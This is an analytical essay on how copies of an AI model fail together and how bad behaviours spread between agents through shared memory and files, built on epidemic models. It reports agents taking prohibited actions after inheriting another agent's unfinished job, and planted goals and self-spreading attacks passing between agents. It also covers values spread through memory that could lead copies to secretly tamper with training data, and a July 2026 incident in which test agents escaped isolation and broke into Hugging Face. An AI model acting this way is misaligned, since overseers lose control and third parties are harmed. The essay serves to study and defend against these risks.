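Copies of an AI model that share a hidden flaw can all fail at the same time without exchanging messages. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the clearest limit of the comparison between copies and people. The basic epidemic model can't represent it, because in that model every new case comes from an earlier one.

### Two kinds of outbreak

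Epidemiologists also study outbreaks with a shared cause, but they classify them separately from the kind the basic model describes. Columbia University's short glossary *types of epidemic* defines a point-source epidemic as one in which everybody catches the disease at the same time, usually from a single exposure, whereas a person-to-person epidemic spreads as a function of R0. National Geographic's example of a point-source epidemic is a group of people who fall ill after eating the same food.

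Suppose 80 wedding guests get a kind of food poisoning that doesn't pass between people. R0 is zero, yet 80 people are ill. Isolating the first guest to fall ill protects nobody, while throwing away the food protects everyone who hasn't eaten yet. There is also very little warning, because the wedding can go from no cases to 80 in one evening, whereas a person-to-person epidemic starts with a few cases and grows.

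Shared weights make copies susceptible to the same triggers, but a flaw in the weights has no effect until a copy meets a context that triggers it. For many copies to fail together, their contexts must also have something in common. They might all depend on a software library that changes overnight, read the same news story, or receive the same new line in their instructions. If they meet the trigger at different times, the failures look more like what the glossary calls a continuous-source epidemic, such as one from polluted drinking water.

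### Hard inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical systems, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 runs, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same run only once in 100 million runs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why writing programs independently doesn't make them fail independently. Of all the programs that programmers might write, let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The average of this probability over all inputs is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally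 hard.

An example with two coins shows how a shared condition makes failures coincide. Under one condition, both coins have a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, both have a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. About 99% of inputs cause no failures, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest ones. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With these differences in difficulty, a vote needs seventeen programs to be as reliable. Voting can even make matters worse. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a large group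 voting on it will almost certainly get it wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee's argument also applies to AI copies, but the randomness comes from sampling an answer from those the model's weights make possible, rather than drawing a program from everything programmers might write. θ(x) becomes the probability that a copy fails on input x. If the operator turns off the randomness, θ(x) is always 0 or 1, so copies that receive the same input all fail or all succeed.

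In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how often AI-written programs fail on the same inputs. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. This time, AI coding agents using 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test, and the researchers ran each of those on the same million random inputs.

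At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

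Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible teams of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. But over half of the single-program average comes from one very faulty program that failed on more than 10,000 inputs, and voting removed its individual mistakes. The worst teams still failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which at least two programs in each language failed. These were probably the same inputs, and voting among programs with the same misunderstanding could not have fixed those failures.

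In some systems, the overlap is complete. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two procedures that checked a satellite catalogue using the same table of constants. When the table was wrong, both procedures gave the same wrong answer, because no input could make them disagree. Rechecking the catalogue's own documentation helped expose the errors. Copies of a model share weights in a similar way, although different contexts and random sampling can sometimes make them disagree.

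### Correlation and the effective number of copies

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how many copies will fail on a given day. All the copies have the same probability P of failing that day, but P varies from day to day. It may be almost zero on most days and almost one when something triggers a flaw. For a given value of P, the copies fail independently. But the forecaster doesn't know P in advance, so one failure is evidence that P is high that day and that more copies will fail.

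Let m be the average of P. By the same reasoning as for hard inputs, two copies both fail with probability m² + Var(P). Dividing the extra term by the variance of a single copy's outcome gives the correlation between the failures of any two copies:

ρ = Var(P) / (m(1 − m)).

This is the same intraclass correlation as in the previous section, but the group is now all the copies running on the same day, which may have very different contexts. A correlation near 1 among runs in the same context doesn't imply a high correlation across this larger group. If context completely determines whether a copy fails, but each copy's context is unrelated to the others', failures are still independent across the deployment.

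The share of n copies that fail has a variance of

(m(1 − m)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent failures, only the first factor would be there. The share therefore varies as much as it would with a smaller number of independent copies, called the effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number of independent copies approaches 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.1, a million copies are equivalent to no more than ten independent ones. Ferreira applies this formula to copies of one model and compares them to voltmeters from the same factory. Averaging many readings cancels the random noise but leaves any calibration error the voltmeters all share.

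A forecaster can be uncertain about P for two reasons, with very different consequences. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each copy has a 10% risk of failing today, and a 90% chance that none has any risk. The average risk is then 1%, and ρ is about 0.09. These numbers could describe either a permanent flaw that the model has a 10% chance of having or a trigger that occurs on one randomly chosen day in ten.

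With 1,000 copies, the forecast for today is the same in both cases. Over 30 days, the chance of seeing any failure stays at 10% if the flaw is permanent but rises to 96% if the trigger is random. Testing is much more likely to reveal the permanent flaw. If that flaw exists, 50 test runs have a 99.5% chance of revealing it. Fifty test runs on a single day have only about a 10% chance of revealing the random trigger, because the trigger is absent on most days.

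### A thousand copies

ρ and the average risk don't fully determine how likely different numbers of failures are. The forecaster also has to choose a distribution for P. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

a = m(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The number of failures then follows a beta-binomial distribution. For an average risk of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. The chance that none of n copies fails is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) over every whole number j from 0 to n − 1. With 1,000 copies, this is about 65%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 35%.

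The table shows the results for other values of ρ. Each row has the same average of ten failures a day.

| ρ | Effective number of copies | At least 1 fails | At least 100 fail | At least 500 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1,000 | 99.996% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 91 | 91% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 35% | 2.6% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
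| 1 (all or none) | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Higher correlation makes a day with at least one failure less likely, because the same average number of failures falls on fewer days. Mathematically, this is because (1 − P)^n, the chance that no copy fails, is convex in P. The same kind of convexity explains why more people escape an epidemic when susceptibility varies.

The effective number describes how much the share of failures varies, and a forecaster shouldn't use it to calculate the chance of at least one failure. For example, 1,000 copies with an effective number of 9.9 have a 35% chance of at least one failure, while ten independent copies would have about a 10% chance.

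The choice of distribution also matters. The example with a 10% chance of a 10% risk has almost the same ρ as the middle row of the table. But its chance of at least one failure is 10% rather than 35%, and its chance of at least 100 failures is about 5%, roughly twice the figure in the table. Eckhardt and Lee had warned that a single correlation coefficient was unlikely to capture all of this complexity.

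### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

Some harms need only one failure. A single copy could publish a hospital's patient records or start an escape to an outside server, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one copy fails. Treating 1,000 copies as a single agent puts that chance at 1%, but the true figure is 35% if ρ is 0.1 and nearly 100% if failures are independent.

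Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate this kind of risk for requests to a model. If request i has a probability pᵢ of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of producing a harmful output. This averages one harmful output a day. If the outputs are independent, there is about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

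This formula is correct even for copies with identical weights, as long as the probabilities are known. If the probabilities all depend on something uncertain, such as a possible hidden flaw, the forecaster has to calculate the result for each possibility and then average the results. Putting average probabilities into the formula makes the estimate too high.

Other harms occur only if many copies fail. A hundred faulty trading agents might move a market that would barely react to one. For such harms, treating all copies as one agent can make the estimated risk too low or too high. At a ρ of 0.1, the chance that at least 100 copies fail is 2.6%, so the one-agent estimate of 1% is too low. The chance that at least 500 fail is about 0.005%, so the same estimate is about 200 times too high. The one-agent estimate is right when the harm requires about 160 copies to fail.

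The one-agent estimate can fall short by only a limited amount. If an average of ten copies fail each day, the chance that at least k copies fail can't exceed 10/k, because otherwise the average would exceed ten. That chance is at most 10% for 100 copies, 2% for 500 and 1% for all 1,000. The one-agent model therefore gives the highest possible figure only for harms that require every copy to fail.

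A deployment could reach the 10% limit. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 copies use the same payment tool, and all 100 fail whenever the tool's format changes, which happens on one day in ten. The average risk per copy is still 1%, but 100 copies fail together on 10% of days. A forecaster who treated the deployment as a single agent would miss this, because the shared cause affects only some of the copies.

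Assuming that copies fail independently has the opposite weakness, because it gives the highest chance of at least one failure but makes mass failures look almost impossible. Under this assumption, the chance that 100 or more copies fail is about 1 in 10⁶⁴, so even a small probability of a common cause would account for nearly all the risk of mass failure.

When a safety check is in place, harm requires more than one failure. For example, if one copy writes code and another reviews it, a bug gets through only if both make a mistake. If each has a 1% error rate and their errors are independent, a bug gets through in one of every 10,000 tasks. If ρ is 0.1, a bug gets through in about 11 of every 10,000. The reviewer still catches about 89% of the writer's bugs, but about eleven times as many get through as a forecaster who assumed independence would expect.

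Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that shared failures are also hard to notice. When every copy makes the same mistake, an operator may take the copies' agreement as confirmation, but agreement is strong evidence only if the copies could plausibly have disagreed.

### How strongly failures coincide in practice

No one seems to have published a measurement of ρ for copies of a leading model doing ordinary work. To measure it, a company would have to run many copies over many days, record their failures, and see how much the overall failure rate rose and fell.

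Ferreira gave many copies of a small model the same arithmetic, logic or counting question and calculated how strongly the correctness of their answers was correlated (ρ). For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ρ was 0.58 on arithmetic. For one with 3 billion, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the type of question. With the randomness turned off, ρ was exactly 1.

These values would make voting among copies of little use. At a ρ of 0.58, 64 copies are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. In a separate arithmetic test with the smaller model, Ferreira lowered ρ from about 0.82 to 0.37 by raising the randomness setting from 0.3 to 1.3, but individual answers also became less accurate. Voting did better than expected from the correlation, because copies that were wrong often gave different wrong answers. At the highest setting, individual copies were right 47% of the time and the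 vote was right 63% of the time.

Ferreira's figures come from an extreme case, in which every copy received the same question. They apply fairly directly when an operator asks several copies to check the same piece of work. They are probably much too high when one copy repairs payment software and another summarises medical notes.

There is far more evidence about different models than about copies of one model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models using two public leaderboards and a set of ratings of job applicants. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from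 the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% figure can't be used as an estimate of ρ. It describes pairs of different models, which might be more or less alike than two copies with different contexts. It also measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ measures whether they tend to be wrong at the same time. Suppose two models made mistakes on unrelated sets of questions, but each question had one tempting wrong answer that both chose whenever they were wrong. Their agreement rate would be 100% and ρ would be zero. If they instead failed on exactly the same questions and each chose among three wrong answers at random, ρ would be 1 and their agreement rate would be one third.

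Some of the answers that models agree on may not be mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models missed the same 160 questions in a test of about 12,000. On one of these, every model gave the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The study attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how agreement between models could affect job applicants. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared errors don't explain all of this increase, since accurate models should agree about who is badly qualified. But rejection by all 20 firms is another harm that requires many failures, and assuming independence would make it look very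 rare.

Using several models instead of one can reduce the overlap in failures, though the benefit may be modest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write. They used file compression, since two texts with similar structure compress better together. They then formed teams of five models that wrote as differently as possible. Under majority vote, these teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable teams. Tieman and Markou think the improvement was small partly because current models are not very diverse.

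### A shared false signal

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what happens when AI agents that behave alike act in the same financial market. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each model's trades that a gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain, and compared what was left. About half of the remaining variance was common to the models, so adding more models could not remove it. More capable models had more in common.

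The second part comes closer to a deployment of copies, because each simulated market contained only agents that all used the same model and traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents received a fairly accurate signal of it. As agents replaced more of the random traders, the market price followed the true value more closely. Sharing a model helped here because the agents all pushed the price in the right direction.

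Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of commentary to every agent's context in every round, all claiming that the signal overstated the true value by 25–30%. Pricing errors grew as agents replaced random traders. Once no random traders were left, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Orders from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral commentary, orders from all three models had done so every time.

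The agents' similarity therefore helped or harmed depending on what they had all read. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from shared weights. The commentary included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so agents built on different models might have made the same mistake. Ross and colleagues' analysis implies that mixing models removes only the errors caused by shared training, not those caused by shared information. Each agent could also see prices that the others had moved, so the agents weren't entirely separate. Ross and colleagues varied the share of AI traders but didn't test how the results depend on the total number of traders.

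Ross and colleagues also disagree with Kim and colleagues about whether buying models from different companies helps. Ross and colleagues found that sharing a provider didn't significantly predict correlated trading, but they studied only seven models, which gave them 21 pairs. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and found that those from the same company made more similar mistakes. Their result is more convincing on this point, although both studies found that capable models resemble one another even across companies.

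### One correction for every copy

A health service has to vaccinate people one at a time, but an operator can correct every copy at once by changing their shared instructions or replacing the weights. This can greatly reduce the total harm from a shared flaw. Suppose a flaw makes all 1,000 copies fail together on one day in 100. Left uncorrected, it will cause about 3,650 failures a year on average. If the operator fixes it after the first bad day, the average will be below 1,000. If the same number of failures came from hundreds of unrelated flaws, fixing one of them would make little difference.

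The correction can't undo failures that have already happened, so its value also depends on how quickly the trigger reaches the copies. If it reaches 100 copies a day and the operator needs two days to respond, about 200 copies fail and the other 800 are safe. If it reaches all of them within an hour, the operator can only prevent the next occurrence, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible and needs only one bad day.

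An operator can sometimes predict a failure before it happens. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely individual test requests are to produce a bad output, even when none has yet done so, and use the riskiest ones to predict failures across a much larger number of requests. A developer can then fix the problem for every copy before release. Like the forecasts of Angell and colleagues, these predictions are reliable only if real requests resemble the test requests.

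A correction can also cause copies to fail together, because a badly worded instruction reaches every copy as quickly as a good one. Operators can limit this risk by updating a few copies first and watching them, but the other copies keep the old flaw in the meantime. Operators also can't correct copies they don't control. If people have downloaded a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make them use it.

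Gradient Institute recommends using a variety of models and prompts, along with checks that don't rely on a language model, such as human review. Variety makes it less likely that one trigger defeats everything at once, so something is more likely to keep working during repairs. But a mixture is harder to repair than a single model, because an operator with five different models may have to find and fix five different flaws.

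## When copies influence one another

Copies that share a flaw can fail together without any contact, but many deployed copies also send each other messages, edit the same files and read notes that earlier sessions saved to memory. What one copy writes can become part of another's context and change how it acts, while the weights of both stay the same. A behaviour can then spread almost as a disease does. It starts in one copy, other copies adopt it after reading that copy's output, and some of them pass it on.

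### Values that spread through memory

Alex Mallen describes a worrying version of this in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025). Suppose a model sometimes objects to how its developer handles AI welfare. Most copies that notice this do something small and short-sighted about it, but occasionally one writes a note in long-term memory urging later copies to do more. After many rounds, a rare inclination could become a lasting goal, strong enough to motivate a copy to secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

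Mallen expects dangerous values to be especially good at spreading, because a copy with long-term aims has a motive to influence later copies, while one that cares only about its current task does not. Tests before release could easily miss the problem, partly because testers can't recreate a memory that builds up over months of use. But because the weights never changed, the developer can still delete the memory to return the model to its original state, or use a copy without access to the memory to monitor the others.

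A weakness of the selection argument is that copies also have to accept what they read, and a convenient shortcut may spread much faster than a long-term plan to gain power. In the near term, cheating and careless work seem more likely to spread this way than ambitious goals.

Mallen called the risk speculative because there were no clear examples and nobody knew what medium the values would spread through. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues have since made behaviours spread in the laboratory (*Mind Viruses*, 2026). They arranged chains of brief meetings between pairs of agents and wiped every agent's context between meetings, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it to a file. The most successful ideas kept spreading at a fairly steady rate from one meeting to the next. Some changed as they spread. One began as a stance on AI rights, but after several meetings it had been reduced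 to the practice of treating the next agent as a real mind.

Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed on any of the harmful or unwanted actions that the researchers tried to plant. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts at this kind of spread, none very successful. Because they designed the ideas to spread, their experiments show that such spread can happen but don't measure how often it would start by itself.

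### The Tencent model

Wu and colleagues at Tencent built their epidemic model partly to explain how so many agents could have been drawn into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In their model, a session can turn bad by itself (a seed), adopt bad behaviour from another session (contagion), or stop behaving badly (recovery). A session counts as recovered whether it corrects itself or an operator shuts it down or resets it.

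A seed can be very unlikely in any one decision but likely across a whole deployment. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a seed, ten million independent decisions will almost certainly produce at least one. If seeds were ten times rarer, the chance of at least one would still be 63%, and that seed could spread just as far.

How far it spreads depends on three quantities. An infected session sends its output to other sessions at a rate λ and stops being infected at a rate γ, so it reaches d = λ/γ others on average. Each of them adopts the behaviour with probability q. If all sessions are identical,

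R0 = dq.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent rule. An idea can spread widely if each infected agent meets more than 1/q others, where q is the chance that each of them adopts it. If an infected session reaches d others, R0 is dq, and when R0 is below 1, one seed leads to an average of 1/(1 − dq) infected sessions, including itself. For example, if an infected session reaches three others and each has a 20% chance of adopting the behaviour, R0 is 0.6 and the average outbreak has 2.5 sessions. If the chance is 50%, R0 is 1.5 and a large outbreak is possible, though with a constant recovery rate about two thirds of seeds would still die out by chance.

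For a deployment with several model families, Wu and colleagues replace the single number with a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the average number of type-b sessions that one infected type-a session infects:

K_ba = (λ_ab / γ_a) × q_ab.

R0 is then the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which infections eventually grow from one generation to the next.

For example, suppose half of the sessions have a 60% chance of adopting a behaviour, the other half have a 10% chance, and every infected session reaches two others. If sessions mix at random, the average chance of adoption is 35%, so R0 is 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 and outbreaks die out. If each half communicates only with itself, the average is still 35%, but R0 is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in the more susceptible half, where an outbreak can grow. The two halves could be copies of one model with different instructions, so identical weights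 don't justify using the simpler formula.

Contacts between copies may be hard to count. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, where each run is supposed to be separate. In one common default configuration, they sent information from one run to another, but a different configuration blocked it. They gave the receiving run the sender's address, so this doesn't show that agents would find the connection by themselves.

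### A test of adoption

Wu and colleagues then measured how readily models continue bad behaviour they inherit. They wrote 20 scenarios, including a customer refund, a medical data task and a software release, each with one prohibited action. In one condition, the model received a legitimate task. In another, a user directly asked for the prohibited action. In the third, the model took over a half-finished job in which an earlier agent was about to take that action, and was told only to continue.

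| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Inherited unsafe job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The percentages are the share of scenarios in which the model took the prohibited action. Each model's weights were the same in all three columns, so a model that almost never misbehaves from a clean start can still be very susceptible to another agent's example.

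In this small test, each model attempted each scenario once per condition. Zero failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%, so the low figures for legitimate tasks don't show that seeds are rare. A version of Qwen with weakened safety training also wrote all of the inherited jobs, and natural failures might be more or less persuasive.

More importantly, nobody observed a chain of spread. Each test ended with the agent that inherited the job, and the scoring counted only completed harmful actions. An agent might carry out a harmful plan without telling anyone, or pass it on without carrying it out. The 40–95% therefore shouldn't be used as q to conclude that an outbreak needs each infected session to reach only one to three others. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from their results in this way.

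Adoption didn't rise steadily with exposure either. DeepSeek never completed the harmful action after inheriting a quarter, half or three quarters of the earlier agent's output, but did so 85% of the time after inheriting all of it. In the partial cases it mostly timed out or left the job unresolved, so the absence of harm doesn't show that it recovered. The formulas for varied susceptibility assume that small exposures add up, so they don't work well for a behaviour that spreads only when a copy receives the whole of it.

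### A projection with identical agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) projected an outbreak across a whole population. They first tested a self-spreading attack on an isolated network, where it succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The success rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant of five models to 84% for the least resistant.

They then imagined 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active installations of OpenClaw, the agent software they had tested. Every agent meets five others in each cycle, and every meeting carries the same chance of infection. Operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the infection again immediately. The share of agents infected levels off at 95–97%, depending on the model. If operators clean up half of the infected agents per cycle, it levels off at 37–58%.

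Zhang and colleagues label some of their curves with an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2, but they count only the new infections that each infected agent causes in one cycle. Epidemiologists count new infections over the whole time an agent stays infected, which gives an R0 between 21 and 32. With an R0 that high, almost any model predicts that nearly every agent becomes infected, so the result depends mainly on the assumption of five fresh opportunities for infection per cycle.

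Their own trials show why a single success rate may not be enough. Blocking unapproved commands completely stopped the attack's harmful commands, but agents still passed the attack on in about 70% of trials, compared with 76% before. These agents resembled people who carry a disease without symptoms, and an operator who tracked only harmful actions would have thought the outbreak was over.

### Who infects whom

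*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the contacts that Zhang and colleagues had assumed. It simulated groups of people who each had their own AI assistant. The assistants had private memories and never communicated directly, but they read and wrote files that their users shared. The researchers planted an unwanted goal in a few files and recorded which assistants adopted it.

Each of the 12 largest simulations had three planted files and 30 assistants running on one model. Of the 360 assistants, 318 became infected. About 53% of the infected assistants did not infect any others, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions and one assistant infected 19 others.

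Chance explains part of this unevenness. Each infected assistant could have infected at most about 0.9 others on average, because each infection has only one source and some came directly from the planted files. If all infected assistants had been equally infectious, chance alone would have left about 41% infecting no one and the top 20% causing about 53% of transmissions. Spreading was clearly more uneven than that, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Late infections having too little time to spread doesn't fully explain the unevenness either, since 43% of assistants infected in roughly the first half of a simulation infected no one.

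The paper also fitted the dispersion parameter k, where a small value means that a few cases cause most infections.

| Model | Average number infected by each early case | k | Share of assistants infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | Over 1,000 | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 1.18 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 | 0.62 | 90–100% |
| All four | 1.7 | 0.79 | 60–100% |

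The values for Kimi and DeepSeek are in the range that epidemiologists have estimated for SARS and COVID-19, while Luna showed no extra unevenness. These estimates are rough because each model has only three simulations and 19 to 30 early cases. Without the assistant that infected 19 others, Kimi's early average would fall from 2.1 to about 1.4. The researchers also had to infer who infected whom from the order in which assistants read files.

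Some assistants became superspreaders even though all the assistants in a simulation had the same weights. The main cause seems to have been how widely they were read. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation. In one case, a single file infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Being well connected had almost no effect on whether an assistant eventually caught the infection. Among equally active assistants, 93% of the well-connected ones caught it, compared with 92% of the others.

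The epidemic results on uneven contacts therefore carry over to copies, except that a copy catches a behaviour from what it reads and spreads it through what it writes. People catch a disease and pass it on through the same meetings, which is why variation in contacts raises R0 by a factor of 1 + CV². A copy that writes a company's weekly report may have thousands of readers but read very little itself. If a copy's readership is unrelated to its chance of infection, variation in readership makes spreading more uneven without raising R0. In these simulations the two were somewhat related, because widely read assistants tended to be more active and to become infected earlier. A forecaster would need to measure reading and writing separately.

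Limited contact also slowed the spread. Zhang and colleagues' projection rises steeply and levels off within about eight cycles for the least resistant model. In the file-sharing simulations, infections grew at a roughly constant rate of one assistant every two time steps, because only 77 to 148 of the 870 possible writer–reader pairs connected. Of the 42 assistants that escaped infection, 25 never read a file the researchers had identified as infected. The two studies used different attacks, so the simulations don't directly test the projection, but they suggest that the assumption of equal contacts may matter more than the assumption of equal susceptibility.

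### Outbreaks that die out

Like epidemics, infections among AI copies can also die out by chance. In smaller simulations with one planted file, 43% of runs with Luna and 7% with DeepSeek ended without the infection spreading beyond the assistants that had read that file. Some of these failures reflect how particular groups shared their files rather than luck, but they show that one introduction often isn't enough for an infection to spread.

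The extinction formula for diseases may still overestimate the chance that an outbreak dies out. With an R0 of 1.66 and a k of 0.79, it puts that chance at 64% for an outbreak starting from one infected assistant and 26% for one starting from three. On that basis, about three of the 12 large simulations should have had no outbreak, but all 12 had one.

One possible explanation is that the estimates of R0 and k are imprecise. Another is that a file stays infectious after its author has moved on, whereas a person who recovers from a disease stops spreading it. In one simulation, a chain of infections stalled for 23 time steps and then resumed when assistants read older files. In another, the first assistant to read a planted file didn't adopt the goal, but three later readers did, and the chains they started accounted for 25 of the 28 infections.

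This also affects the Tencent formula. If d counts only the contacts that occur while a session is infected, it leaves out any copy that reads the session's files afterwards. Resetting a copy ends its infection, but its files may still infect others, so an operator has to find and remove them too.

### Whether spread uses up the susceptible copies

Outbreaks among copies may stop early because the most susceptible copies adopt the behaviour first. In the earlier example of a population with two types of people and an R0 of 2.5, this selective depletion lowered the herd immunity threshold from 60% to about 38%. For the same effect to occur among copies, their differences have to last, adopting the behaviour has to remove them from the group at risk, and that group can't keep refilling.

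Some evidence suggests that copies can differ lastingly in how readily they adopt an idea or goal. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with no defined role were more likely to take up and pass on an idea than agents with a coding task. An operator who gives each copy its previous role after every restart preserves that difference. In the file-sharing simulations, one Luna assistant read six infected versions of files without adopting the goal. Luna assistants adopted it in 69% of readings in the smaller simulations, so six independent refusals would occur less than once in 1,000 cases. Perhaps something in that assistant's context made it resistant. But DeepSeek assistants adopted the goal at essentially every reading, so an outbreak among them would leave essentially no resistant members behind.

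Infection also has to leave a copy protected, and it often doesn't. In the Tencent model, a reset session becomes susceptible again. *Share-Borne AI Virus* likewise notes that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next infected file can reinfect it. If copies stay infected through every restart, as they did in all 90 trials in which Zhang and colleagues tested this, they can keep exposing the others indefinitely. Even fairly resistant copies may then eventually adopt the behaviour.

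Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, compared epidemic models with and without immunity. In a simulated evacuation, 24 agents watched one another and could become alarmed. The alarmed share rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at an average of 22%, though individual runs settled anywhere from 0% to 76%. A model in which agents that had calmed down could become alarmed again fitted this better than one with lasting immunity, which predicts that alarm eventually disappears. Neither model reproduced both the early peak and the later plateau.

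Variation in susceptibility still has an effect when infection leaves no immunity and people can catch it repeatedly, but the effect is different. In a uniform population with an R0 of 2.5, about 60% would be infected at any time once the numbers settled. With the two types from the earlier example, half the population at a susceptibility of 1.8 and half at 0.2, the figure is about 41%, because the more susceptible half spends more of its time already infected. The infection still never dies out by itself, and everybody catches it sooner or later. If contexts change much faster than the behaviour spreads, the figure returns to 60%.

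New copies can also let an outbreak grow again. Suppose infection does give full protection, and an outbreak among the two types has just reached its threshold of 38%, so that each case infects about one other copy. If the operator replaces the protected copies with new ones in the same roles, each case again infects 2.5 others. If the operator keeps the protected copies but doubles the deployment with new ones, each case infects about 1.8. An operator can start thousands of copies in an afternoon, whereas births in a human population take decades to have a similar effect.

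### Immunity by instruction

A warning can also protect copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions, and infection fell almost to zero. It stayed low even when the researchers tried to develop ideas that could overcome the warning. In many cases, a warned agent also persuaded an infected one to remove the idea from its instructions and record what had happened.

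Zhang and colleagues had less success. Adding general advice to be careful reduced their attack's success rate from 65% to 55% across four models, and the strongest warning reduced it to 37%. Agents with that warning therefore kept about 57% of their original susceptibility. At an R0 of 2.5, a herd immunity threshold exists only if protected individuals keep less than 40%. An infected agent with five contacts per cycle would still infect almost two of them. An isolated environment in which agents couldn't permanently change their own instructions did stop the spread.

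The two studies used different attacks and mostly different models, so a warning's effect in one setting is a poor guide to its effect in another. But if a warning works, selective depletion matters little, because an operator can give the warning to every copy at once, including copies that have not encountered the attack.

The herd immunity threshold could plausibly be lower in a closed group of long-running agents with fixed roles, if agents that recovered from an attack kept a record of it and became resistant. Even then, the protection would last only until somebody cleared their memories or the attack changed enough that they no longer recognised it.

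## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Nearly all of the attackers were copies of one model, but they had different tasks, budgets and histories. The incident therefore gives some evidence, though not from a designed experiment, about how copies with the same weights respond to the same bad idea.

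Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. One plausible reading of the two reports is that agents differed greatly in whether they came across the attack, but very little in whether they joined once they had. Other explanations fit the same figures, and some fit the timing better.

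### A request for help

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Starting on 7 July, it launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

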